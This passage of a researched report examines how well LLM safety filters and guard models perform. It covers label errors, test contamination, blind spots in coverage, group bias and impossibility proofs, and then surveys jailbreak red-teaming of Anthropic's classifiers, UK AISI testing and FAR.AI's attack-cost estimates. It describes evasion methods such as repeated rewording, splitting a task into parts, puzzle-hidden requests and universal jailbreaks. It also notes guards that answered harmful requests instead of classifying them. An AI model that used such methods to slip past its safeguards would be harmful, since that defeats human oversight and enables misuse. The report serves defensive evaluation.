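All these measures treat the labels as correct. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) checked the labels on 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. They chose prompts that were hard for a classifier to judge and had people label them again. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of the prompts. The annotators also disagreed with one another fairly often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Easy prompts would presumably cause fewer disagreements, so the labels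 in the whole collection are probably more reliable than this.

Some conflicts arise because datasets label different things. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that BeaverTails, which Harsh and colleagues used, labels a question and its answer together. A harmful question followed by a refusal therefore counts as safe, and a filter that flags the question is marked wrong, though it would be marked right if the question were labeled alone. Even when they could see the answer, the BeaverTails annotators agreed with one another only 81.68% of the time.

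Harsh and colleagues' labels have a similar weakness. They labeled each RealToxicityPrompts example by averaging the toxicity of the prompt and of the text that followed it, but say they tested the guards on the prompts alone, so a guard may have been marked wrong because of text it wasn't given.

Guard makers sometimes blame the labels for their models' mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) argues that a notable portion of its model's false positives are defensible, such as flags on prompts about covert poisoning that the test labels safe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 apparent failures and attributes a substantial share to disputed labels, though it accepts that most of its model's wrong flags were real errors. Some of these complaints are probably fair, since annotators often disagree. But the makers were judging their own models, and they had little reason to look for verdicts that were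 marked correct only because the label was wrong.

### Prompts the filter has seen before

A guard may do well on a public test because its training data included the test or similar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models for signs of this, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. An IBM guard had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it had done badly on the public prompts too.

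Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. Young's totals imply that about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that allows most prompts will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, stays the same. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but there was no clear change in its recall, which works out at 21–22% on the public prompts and 19–27% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, from about 90% to about a third.

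The reason for the drop is less clear. Young suspects that some public prompts were in the training data but says the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also few and meant to be difficult. Young also found that two guards answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 11% and 14% of their responses, a failure that an application builder would not expect from an accuracy score alone.

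*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for one detector, from a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen examples. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization, but the detector may have failed partly because the task was different. Its maker built it to spot prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that a model reads, while the unseen examples were harmful and harmless requests.

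A filter's makers can check for themselves whether its training data overlaps with its tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test and 3.2% of ToxicChat overlapped with a guard's training data. The check cannot detect translated copies of test items, so the true figures may be higher.

Removing the copies doesn't fully solve the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. Fomin measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious item higher than a random harmless one. One classifier's AUC was 0.996 in the usual test, which uses new items from the same datasets as the training items. Its AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested it on one dataset at a time and kept that whole dataset out of training.

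The likely reason is that many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing the dataset. For instance, the office emails in the training data were harmless, so a classifier could label anything laid out like an office email as harmless. A separate classifier correctly identified an item's dataset 96.6% of the time. The messages the bank's customers write don't resemble any of these datasets, so the lower figure is a better guide to how the filter would perform for the bank.

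### Who does the measuring

Several of the models in Artificial Analysis's comparison come from NVIDIA, its partner in the work. Artificial Analysis says it worked independently, and it published the prompts and settings for every model so others can repeat the test. Nothing suggests that it altered any results, but NVIDIA has a stake in which datasets the test includes and how they are weighted, because the rankings depend heavily on those choices.

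Vendors also advertise the tests they do well on. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's guard models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, with a best score of 86%. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets, so the test has a public and independent source. But a later version of IBM's guard came fifth in Harsh and colleagues' ranking. Both results can be true, and IBM had reason to publicize only the better one.

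A vendor's own figures call for more caution. NVIDIA itself ran the tests reported on its model card, and some of its test data came from the same sources as its training data. Fomin's results give reason to expect lower scores on other data. NVIDIA does disclose the shared sources, and it also reports results on outside tests.

Hu and Young work at universities, and Harsh and colleagues work at Domyn, an AI company with no model in their ranking. But independent researchers have limited access to commercial filters. Young tested only open models because the commercial filters' terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Artificial Analysis included OpenAI's moderation service, but none of these four comparisons covers the standard filters from Microsoft and AWS. Many companies get those filters by default when they rent a model, and there is less public evidence on them than on guard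 models that anyone can download.

### Traffic that nobody may read

The bank could avoid most of these problems by measuring the filter on its own traffic. Precision is easy to measure, because staff can read a sample of the flags and count how many are right. Recall is much harder, because the misses are scattered among the requests that the filter allowed. In the example at the start, 16 of the 989,917 allowed requests were prohibited, so a reviewer would have to read about 62,000 requests, on average, to find one miss.

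Often nobody is allowed to read customers' requests, because a contract or privacy policy forbids it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes having a second model read each request along with the filter's verdict and estimate whether the verdict is right. The researchers train or prompt this model with labelled public data, so no person has to see the customer's text. All three work at Microsoft, which sells filters to customers with such policies.

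The tests covered three open guard models and 13 datasets, always holding out the dataset being tested. The guards were right 58% to 69% of the time. The best checkers, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ten worked examples, correctly judged whether a guard's verdict was right 79% to 84% of the time. A checker this good is close to being a better filter, so the bank might reasonably ask why it isn't using GPT-5.4 to check the requests directly, and the obvious reasons are cost and delay.

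The method is better at finding doubtful verdicts than at estimating how many are wrong. Faulkner and colleagues could accept 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10% by keeping only those that a checker rated most reliable. But the checkers that gave probabilities were badly calibrated on unfamiliar data, with errors of at least 20 percentage points. The bank could use a checker to choose which cases to send to a stronger model, but not to tell a regulator what share of fraud its filter misses.

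Some customers don't allow even a model to read their text. For them, Faulkner and colleagues tried a checker that receives only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each request. It was at most three percentage points more accurate than assuming that the guard's every verdict was right, and for one of the three guards it was slightly less accurate.

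## What a filter covers and what it leaves out

A recall figure describes only the requests a tester gave the filter. Coverage is the share of the harmful uses at issue that reach the filter and fall under one of its rules.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the bank's AI products in a year. Of these, 400 use the telephone assistant, which has no filter. Another 300 ask the chatbot for something that none of the filter's categories mentions, such as help hiding savings from a divorce court. The other 300 want help with scams, which the filter does look for. If its recall is 95%, it stops 285 of them:

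share of misuse stopped = coverage × recall = 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%

Raising recall to 99% would stop 12 more people, while connecting the filter to the telephone assistant could stop up to 380 more. The supplier can truthfully advertise 95% recall whether or not the filter is connected to the assistant. The filter may also catch a few requests outside its categories by luck, which the formula ignores.

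### Harms without a category

Microsoft's standard filter grades four categories of harm, Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, and MD-Judge, a guard model from OpenSafetyLab, has 66. These counts are only a rough guide to coverage, since one broad category can include as much as ten narrow ones. Testing several filters on the same text is more informative.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on about 308,000 sentences from web pages. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard agreed less with each of them, with kappas of 0.34 and 0.30.

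The guards also flagged different kinds of harm. The researchers separately examined sentences that had passed four older filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. Llama Guard flagged these mostly for intellectual property (35%) and privacy (34%). Three quarters of MD-Judge's flags were for toxic or demeaning content, while Qwen3Guard's most common reasons were non-violent crime (24%) and politically sensitive topics (23%). A company that replaced one guard with another would change what its product forbids, even if its written policy stayed the same.

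Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guards flagged. This doesn't mean that 91% of a guard's flags are wrong in normal use, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to delete text from training data, which is a different question from whether a chatbot should answer a request.

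*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on rules that organisations publish. The researchers collected more than 150 policies from eight fields and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. Other models then wrote examples that broke each rule and similar examples that complied with it. The researchers tested 19 filters, including the standard ones from Microsoft and AWS, which most public comparisons leave out. The table gives the recall of six of them. The social media column uses the rules of messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X.

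| Filter | Social media | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55% | 61% | 66% | 76% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | 28% | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 30% | 1% | 2% | 52% |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 15% | 9% | 5% | 47% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |

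Microsoft's filter caught none of the finance violations, as expected of a filter with no category for fraud. It caught only 13% of the social media violations, which is harder to excuse because platform rules often cover hate and sexual content. IBM's filter has high recall but raises more false alarms in some fields. Its published scores imply that about 95% of its finance flags were right, but only 63% of its social media flags.

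Upgrading a filter can also make it worse in some areas. On rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, recall fell from 39% for the larger Llama Guard 3 to 4% for Llama Guard 4. In finance, it rose from 49% to 61%, so a bank that checked only the finance score would have missed the drop.

Language models wrote the test's violations, so real ones may be easier or harder to catch. Two of the researchers also work at Virtue AI, a vendor in this market. But the zeros in the table are too extreme for either fact to explain.

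### Specialist knowledge

A filter can have the right category and still miss the harm because it lacks knowledge of the subject. Choi and colleagues' finance example, about asset "haircuts", is one case. Their medical example is a question about how to give a patient an enema of a solution made for intravenous feeding. The wording sounds like routine nursing, and only someone who knows what the solution is for would see the danger. Their legal example is a question about how to use *voir dire*, the questioning of potential jurors, to exclude people with diverse viewpoints. The procedure is standard, so the problem lies entirely in the stated aim.

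Choi and colleagues, several of whom work at the Korean bank KakaoBank, had experts label 2,275 test examples from the three fields. Their specialist guard beat WildGuard, a general guard from the Allen Institute for AI, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers. Specialist training data probably helps, but the guard's training and test examples came from the same project, which tends to inflate a classifier's scores.

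Advice is difficult for general filters too. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the strongest filters across types of risk. Their average accuracy was about 90% on obvious harms such as fraud, 73% on unlicensed professional advice, and 55% on other sensitive topics such as ethics and politics. A bank needs a filter to catch unlicensed advice nearly as much as obvious harms, because a chatbot that recommends investments may be breaking the law.

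### Other languages

*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guard models in African languages and found that every model family scored highest in English, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97. The paper calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with less training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* also doesn't treat English results as proof of performance in other languages. It reports tracking its model on a separate test in 17 languages during development, to catch versions that missed less harm in English but wrongly flagged more harmless text in the other languages.

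The pattern isn't universal. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 of the configurations were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data. But the study measured the models' own refusals, and a weaker model may look safer in a language it handles poorly simply because it fails to give a useful answer. This wouldn't make a separate filter look safer, because a filter has to interpret a request correctly to block it.

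### Images, sound and video

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models as filters on text, images, audio and video. On average, the models caught 86% of harmful text, 89% of harmful images and 90% of harmful audio, but only 42% of harmful video.

Even the 42% figure overstates the models' performance. Two models caught almost all the harmful videos, but they also flagged about half of the blank clips that the researchers substituted for videos. One of them, the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, flagged 99% of blank images too, so its high recall came largely from flagging nearly everything.

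Harmful combinations are harder still to detect. Average recall was 39% when a text and an image were harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a bank customer might send a photograph of a signature and ask for help practising the handwriting, which together may be preparation for forgery. A company that runs one filter on text and another on images could miss this however good the filters are, because neither checks the text and image together.

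Some guards marketed for images do badly on images without accompanying text. On such images, *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.19 for violence and 0.0025 for weapons. The paper presents a competing guard. The weapons score may also partly reflect a difference in policy, because a photograph of a gun doesn't necessarily break Llama Guard's rules. A customer who wanted to block such photographs would still be unprotected.

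The gap often comes from how the company has connected the filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that adding a safety signal to an image doesn't help a classifier that doesn't read images. The bank's telephone assistant is the simplest example of this problem.

### Who bears the errors

A filter's errors also affect some groups of people more than others. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, run by OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They therefore missed hateful statements that avoid such words, such as one that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. They also wrongly flagged arguments against hate speech and harmless content about Black,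 Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

The same people can suffer from both errors. A gay user may see veiled abuse stay up and then have their reply to it removed.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a particularly hard case. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each judged by at least five members of the relevant community. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though it was built to judge requests to a chatbot, so the test is a somewhat unfair measure of it. But the other systems' agreement with the community was also low overall, and it was mostly worse than chance for the slur reclaimed in Black communities.

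Better rules didn't solve this. Llama Guard's written policy forbids content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which shouldn't cover friendly use within a group, yet the model often flagged it. ShieldGemma receives its policy with each message, so Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its violation scores fell for hateful uses as well as reclaimed ones, so it had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart.

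Stranisci and colleagues found similar differences between groups. Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30% of sentences mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. These rates come from sentences that an older filter had already flagged, so they would be lower on ordinary text. Llama Guard also flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, but 99% of those sentences also contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary. The comparison therefore can't show whether the high rate reflects prejudice or the sexual content.

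A company can easily overlook these errors. Suppose a group of customers writes 2% of the bank's messages, and the filter wrongly flags 30% of the group's harmless messages but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is then about 1.6%, which looks acceptable. To find the problem, the bank would have to measure the group's rate separately, and it may not know which customers belong to the group.

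### Harm spread over many messages

A filter that classifies one message at a time must classify a message the same way whether the conversation around it is harmless or harmful. More training doesn't help, because the two conversations differ only in their other messages or, for some uses, in facts outside the text.

A conversation can do harm without containing a single bad message. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a mental-health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when a user may be at risk of self-harm. If the signs build up gradually over several turns, the assistant may never recommend it. The researchers' remedy is a second model that can redirect the conversation. They have used it in autism therapy at home and in schools, but they say it gives no absolute guarantee.

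More context helps filters. Kang and colleagues found that filters judged conversations more reliably than single requests. The bank gets this benefit only if its filter receives the whole conversation, and loses it when the user starts a new one.

People can also divide a harmful task into harmless parts. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Many of its components also appear in ordinary software, such as the file encryption in backup programs. Someone who knows how the parts fit together can obtain them in separate conversations. A filter that checks single answers can't prevent this without also blocking those parts for people writing ordinary software. It may still stop people who don't know how to divide the task, although Glukhov and colleagues note that a model might supply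 the plan too. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. But a company that sees only its own traffic will still miss a task spread over several providers.

With agents, the harm may lie in an action. Whether "Send the file to this address" is harmful, for example, depends on the file and the address. A company can block harmful actions directly, which is better than judging text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor can enforce a ban on specific actions perfectly if it sees every action and can stop each one. The bank could, for instance, block every attempt by its agent to add a new payee. This doesn't work when the action is ordinary and the harm is in the content. If the agent may send emails, something still has to judge whether an email is a scam.

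### What mathematics rules out

Glukhov and colleagues argue that some filtering is impossible even in principle. Their first argument is that no filter can correctly identify every harmful program. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, deletes every file on the computer. The second program is harmful exactly when P finishes. A filter that always recognized harmful programs could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this limit to nearly every question about what programs do.

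The proof assumes unlimited memory and time. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they see the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the practical problem is hard too.

Their second argument applies to answers of limited length. Suppose the user and the model share a private code that the filter doesn't know, and that a coded version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden. For any answer the filter allows, some code turns a forbidden answer into exactly that text, so the filter would have to block it too. The filter must therefore block everything or nothing.

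This argument requires a model that can apply any code accurately, which Glukhov and colleagues say current models may not manage without extra tools. It also counts a sentence as a violation if it could be a forbidden message in code. "The branch opens at nine" could be a coded scam script, but a bank takes a negligible risk by allowing it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, rely on the fact that a filter usually has less computing power than the model it protects. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. One version requires the solver to calculate

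r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are large primes, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The puzzle's maker knows p and q and can use them as a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to square r and keep squaring the result, t times in all, and can't speed this up by using more computers at once. A suitable t gives a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that a harmful request hidden in this way can be indistinguishable from an innocent prompt to any filter that runs much faster than the model.

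The attack works only if the model finds the puzzle, solves it and obeys the hidden request. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for their proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. Two other theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they assume a model that cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys. Under another theorem, a filter on answers can fail even when it has more computing power than the model. That proof relies on a specially constructed standard of harm, and the researchers note that a filter on answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

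Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes an even broader claim in its headline. The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, so no fast filter can be guaranteed to work for all models. It doesn't show that any model now on sale is one of them. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. That is a good reason to keep looking for such weaknesses, but it is weak evidence of how often today's filters fail.

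Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists only when some procedure can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. Without such a procedure, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, but those mistakes may all involve texts that almost never occur. Some finite list of answers makes up 99.9% of what a model will write. A filter that allowed only the acceptable answers on that list would never let a forbidden one through, and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of answers. Nobody could write out the list, and there is no general method for separating its acceptable answers from its forbidden ones, but its existence shows that the theorem sets no minimum on the average error.

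Some narrow rules are also easy to enforce. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that checked answers for a fixed set of secret values, and none of them leaked in 15,000 attacks. The bank could protect its passwords this way, but it couldn't list every possible scam message. A check for exact text may also miss a secret that comes out in altered form.

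These theorems have little bearing on cases where a person simply asks the bank's chatbot for a scam script. If a guard misses that request, the cause is probably its categories, training examples or threshold, all of which can be improved. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and adversary.

A low average error doesn't limit the damage from adversaries, who choose their requests carefully. If adversaries make a share α of requests, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. For the bank, if one request in 10,000 comes from an adversary, half of those succeed, and each success loses $500, the expected loss is at least $25,000 per million requests, even if the filter never makes a mistake on anyone else.

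## How filters hold up against deliberate evasion

The success rate of adversaries is not a fixed property of a filter, because it depends on how hard they try. An ordinary accuracy test sends each prompt once and records the verdict. A fraudster who wants a scam script from the bank's chatbot can reword the request after each refusal and try again. If every wording had a 4.4% chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeded would be:

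1 − (1 − 0.044)^n

If each attempt were independent, the chance of getting past the filter at least once would be about 36% after 10 attempts and 89% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance may be higher for someone who learns from refusals and will be lower for someone who keeps repeating a bad idea.

The fraudster can also reuse whatever worked. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, and the fraudster's time is worth $100 an hour. If the jailbreak then yields 1,000 scam scripts, each one costs 70 cents. If the bank notices and repairs the filter after ten scripts, each one costs $70, which saves little or nothing over writing them by hand. The filter's recall on ordinary test prompts could be the same in both cases. The useful measures are therefore how much skill, time and money an evasion takes, how many other requests it works on, and how soon the operator detects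 and repairs it.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented case is a developer-run filter, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a list of principles about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to forbid, such as recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude write many prompts and answers of both kinds, then varied their language and style, including the style of known jailbreaks. It added harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms, and trained one classifier on requests and another on answers.

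Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

A lighter version did better on both measures. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude with and without it, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Computing use rose by 23.7%, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, not a statistically significant change in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Some prompts targeted the classifiers specifically, but none were revised after a refusal.

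In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got it to answer at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

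Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept setting them off. Both points are fair, but a week and a $20,000 top prize are small next to what a well-funded group could spend.

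### The second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, found further ways past the first design. They also measured how evasion affects the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 49% and 32% under two of the evasions. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive bad advice, though the gap between the two scores suggests that other evasions could reduce the quality less.

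The team rebuilt the system in three steps. They began with the exchange classifier, which judges the request and answer together. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all the traffic, so that the larger one checked only about a tenth of it. In the final version, a probe of the model's own activations does the screening.

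The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes very little work. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. When the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines their logits:

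z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose a medical student asks how nerve agents affect breathing. With invented logits of 2.0 from the probe and −3.0 from the classifier, the weighted sum is 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−3.0) = −0.25. This is below an invented threshold of zero, so the student gets an answer, although the probe alone would have blocked the question. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

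The table compares the four designs, with the computation used by the first-generation design set at 100. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got harmful answers to at least six of eight test questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
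| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design cuts computing 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four, and about 29-fold compared with the first-generation design. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

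The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in the team's side-by-side comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop was about a third. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

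### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Cunningham and colleagues report that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on all eight questions. For each question, language models listed the details that a harmful answer would contain. An attack worked on a question if the answer it produced included at least half as many of these details as an answer from a model with no safeguards.

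So the result allows for a good deal of leakage. An attack that got full answers to seven questions and a vague answer to the eighth would not count as a universal jailbreak. The single high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, worked on six or seven of the eight. The same paper also quotes a looser definition from the first-generation research, which requires a universal jailbreak to work on only a majority of the questions. The vulnerability would seem to meet that definition.

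The numbers are also too small to show how much the final step improved robustness. If the last system had been exactly as easy to break as the first, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. Compared with the third design, the same chance is 48%, so the test gives almost no evidence that the probe made the system harder to evade. It does show that the system became much cheaper without becoming obviously weaker. (This calculation treats discoveries as random and independent, which is only roughly true.)

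The third design also gives reason for caution about the "0" in the table. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert attackers outside the bounty programme then found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### How long government testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with companies to attack their safeguards and reports what it finds so they can fix the flaws. By late 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public. Getting past the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

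This comparison is the most widely cited sign that safeguards are improving, but it covers only two models, in the area that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, describes a model that took the institute's team about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says that attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defenders have made progress.

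AISI attributes the gains mainly to the money and work that companies put into defences, including separate classifiers. Smarter models don't seem to be much harder to break, so a company can't count on its next model to make up for a weak filter. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness.

The 2026 results are less encouraging. In February, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It then tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over several rounds before the model's release that summer. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and the model seemed just as skilled when jailbroken. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects that further testing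 will uncover similar ones.

The seven-hour figure was for biology, so "within hours" doesn't extend the earlier trend. Unlike real attackers, AISI could also read the filter's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and it saw each verdict immediately. An outsider would probably need longer, but a defence that depends on attackers not knowing the policy gets weaker if the policy leaks.

OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 83% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, 10% with blocking on, and none after repairs. Guarding against the best attack a company knows about is worthwhile, but it leaves the unknown ones, which AISI was finding by other means.

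By September, OpenAI was aiming to make universal jailbreaks slow and laborious to find, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accepts that some probably exist for any model of this kind. Four private testing firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to leave the model's abilities largely intact. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches and took steps to block them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company retests old jailbreaks and has a team on call around the clock to deal with new ones.

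### Putting a price on evasion

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, $58 was enough to cover every area tested, and $24 to cover hacking alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

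Where nobody found a working attack, the full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a statistical lower bound on the price of one, based on 1,000 randomly assembled attacks. In a simple version of the argument, suppose a share p of all such attacks would work. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so p is probably smaller than that. An attacker choosing at random should then expect to try at least 330 or so, and multiplying that number by the cost of each attempt gives a minimum price. FAR.AI's own calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

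The $14,000 price applies to someone searching blindly with FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI also ran 500 attacks designed with expert guidance, and for some models this produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in hours, at around the time FAR.AI could not break them at all. A few hours of an expert's time could cost far less, although few experts would have AISI's access. FAR.AI had also helped Anthropic test earlier classifiers, so Anthropic may have been better prepared for FAR.AI's kind of attack.

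Anthropic, OpenAI and FAR.AI each define a serious jailbreak differently, so one company's "none found" can't be compared directly with another's. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for rating a jailbreak's severity and has proposed one. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### Third-party filters under attack

Filters that a bank can buy or download have had much less testing of this kind. In one of the few recent studies, *EvoHarmBench* (2026) tested several content moderators against an automated attacker that adapted to their verdicts. The strongest moderator was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a filter, and the attacker still got 73.0% of its harmful texts past it in readable form.

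That figure depends heavily on which language model is used for the attack. With a smaller model, the attack succeeded 39.9% of the time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it succeeded 12.3% of the time, largely because GPT-5.5 usually refused to take part or wrote something harmless instead. A filter can therefore look six times as robust if the tester picks a model that usually won't carry out the attack, so suppliers that advertise resistance to attack should say which model they used in testing.

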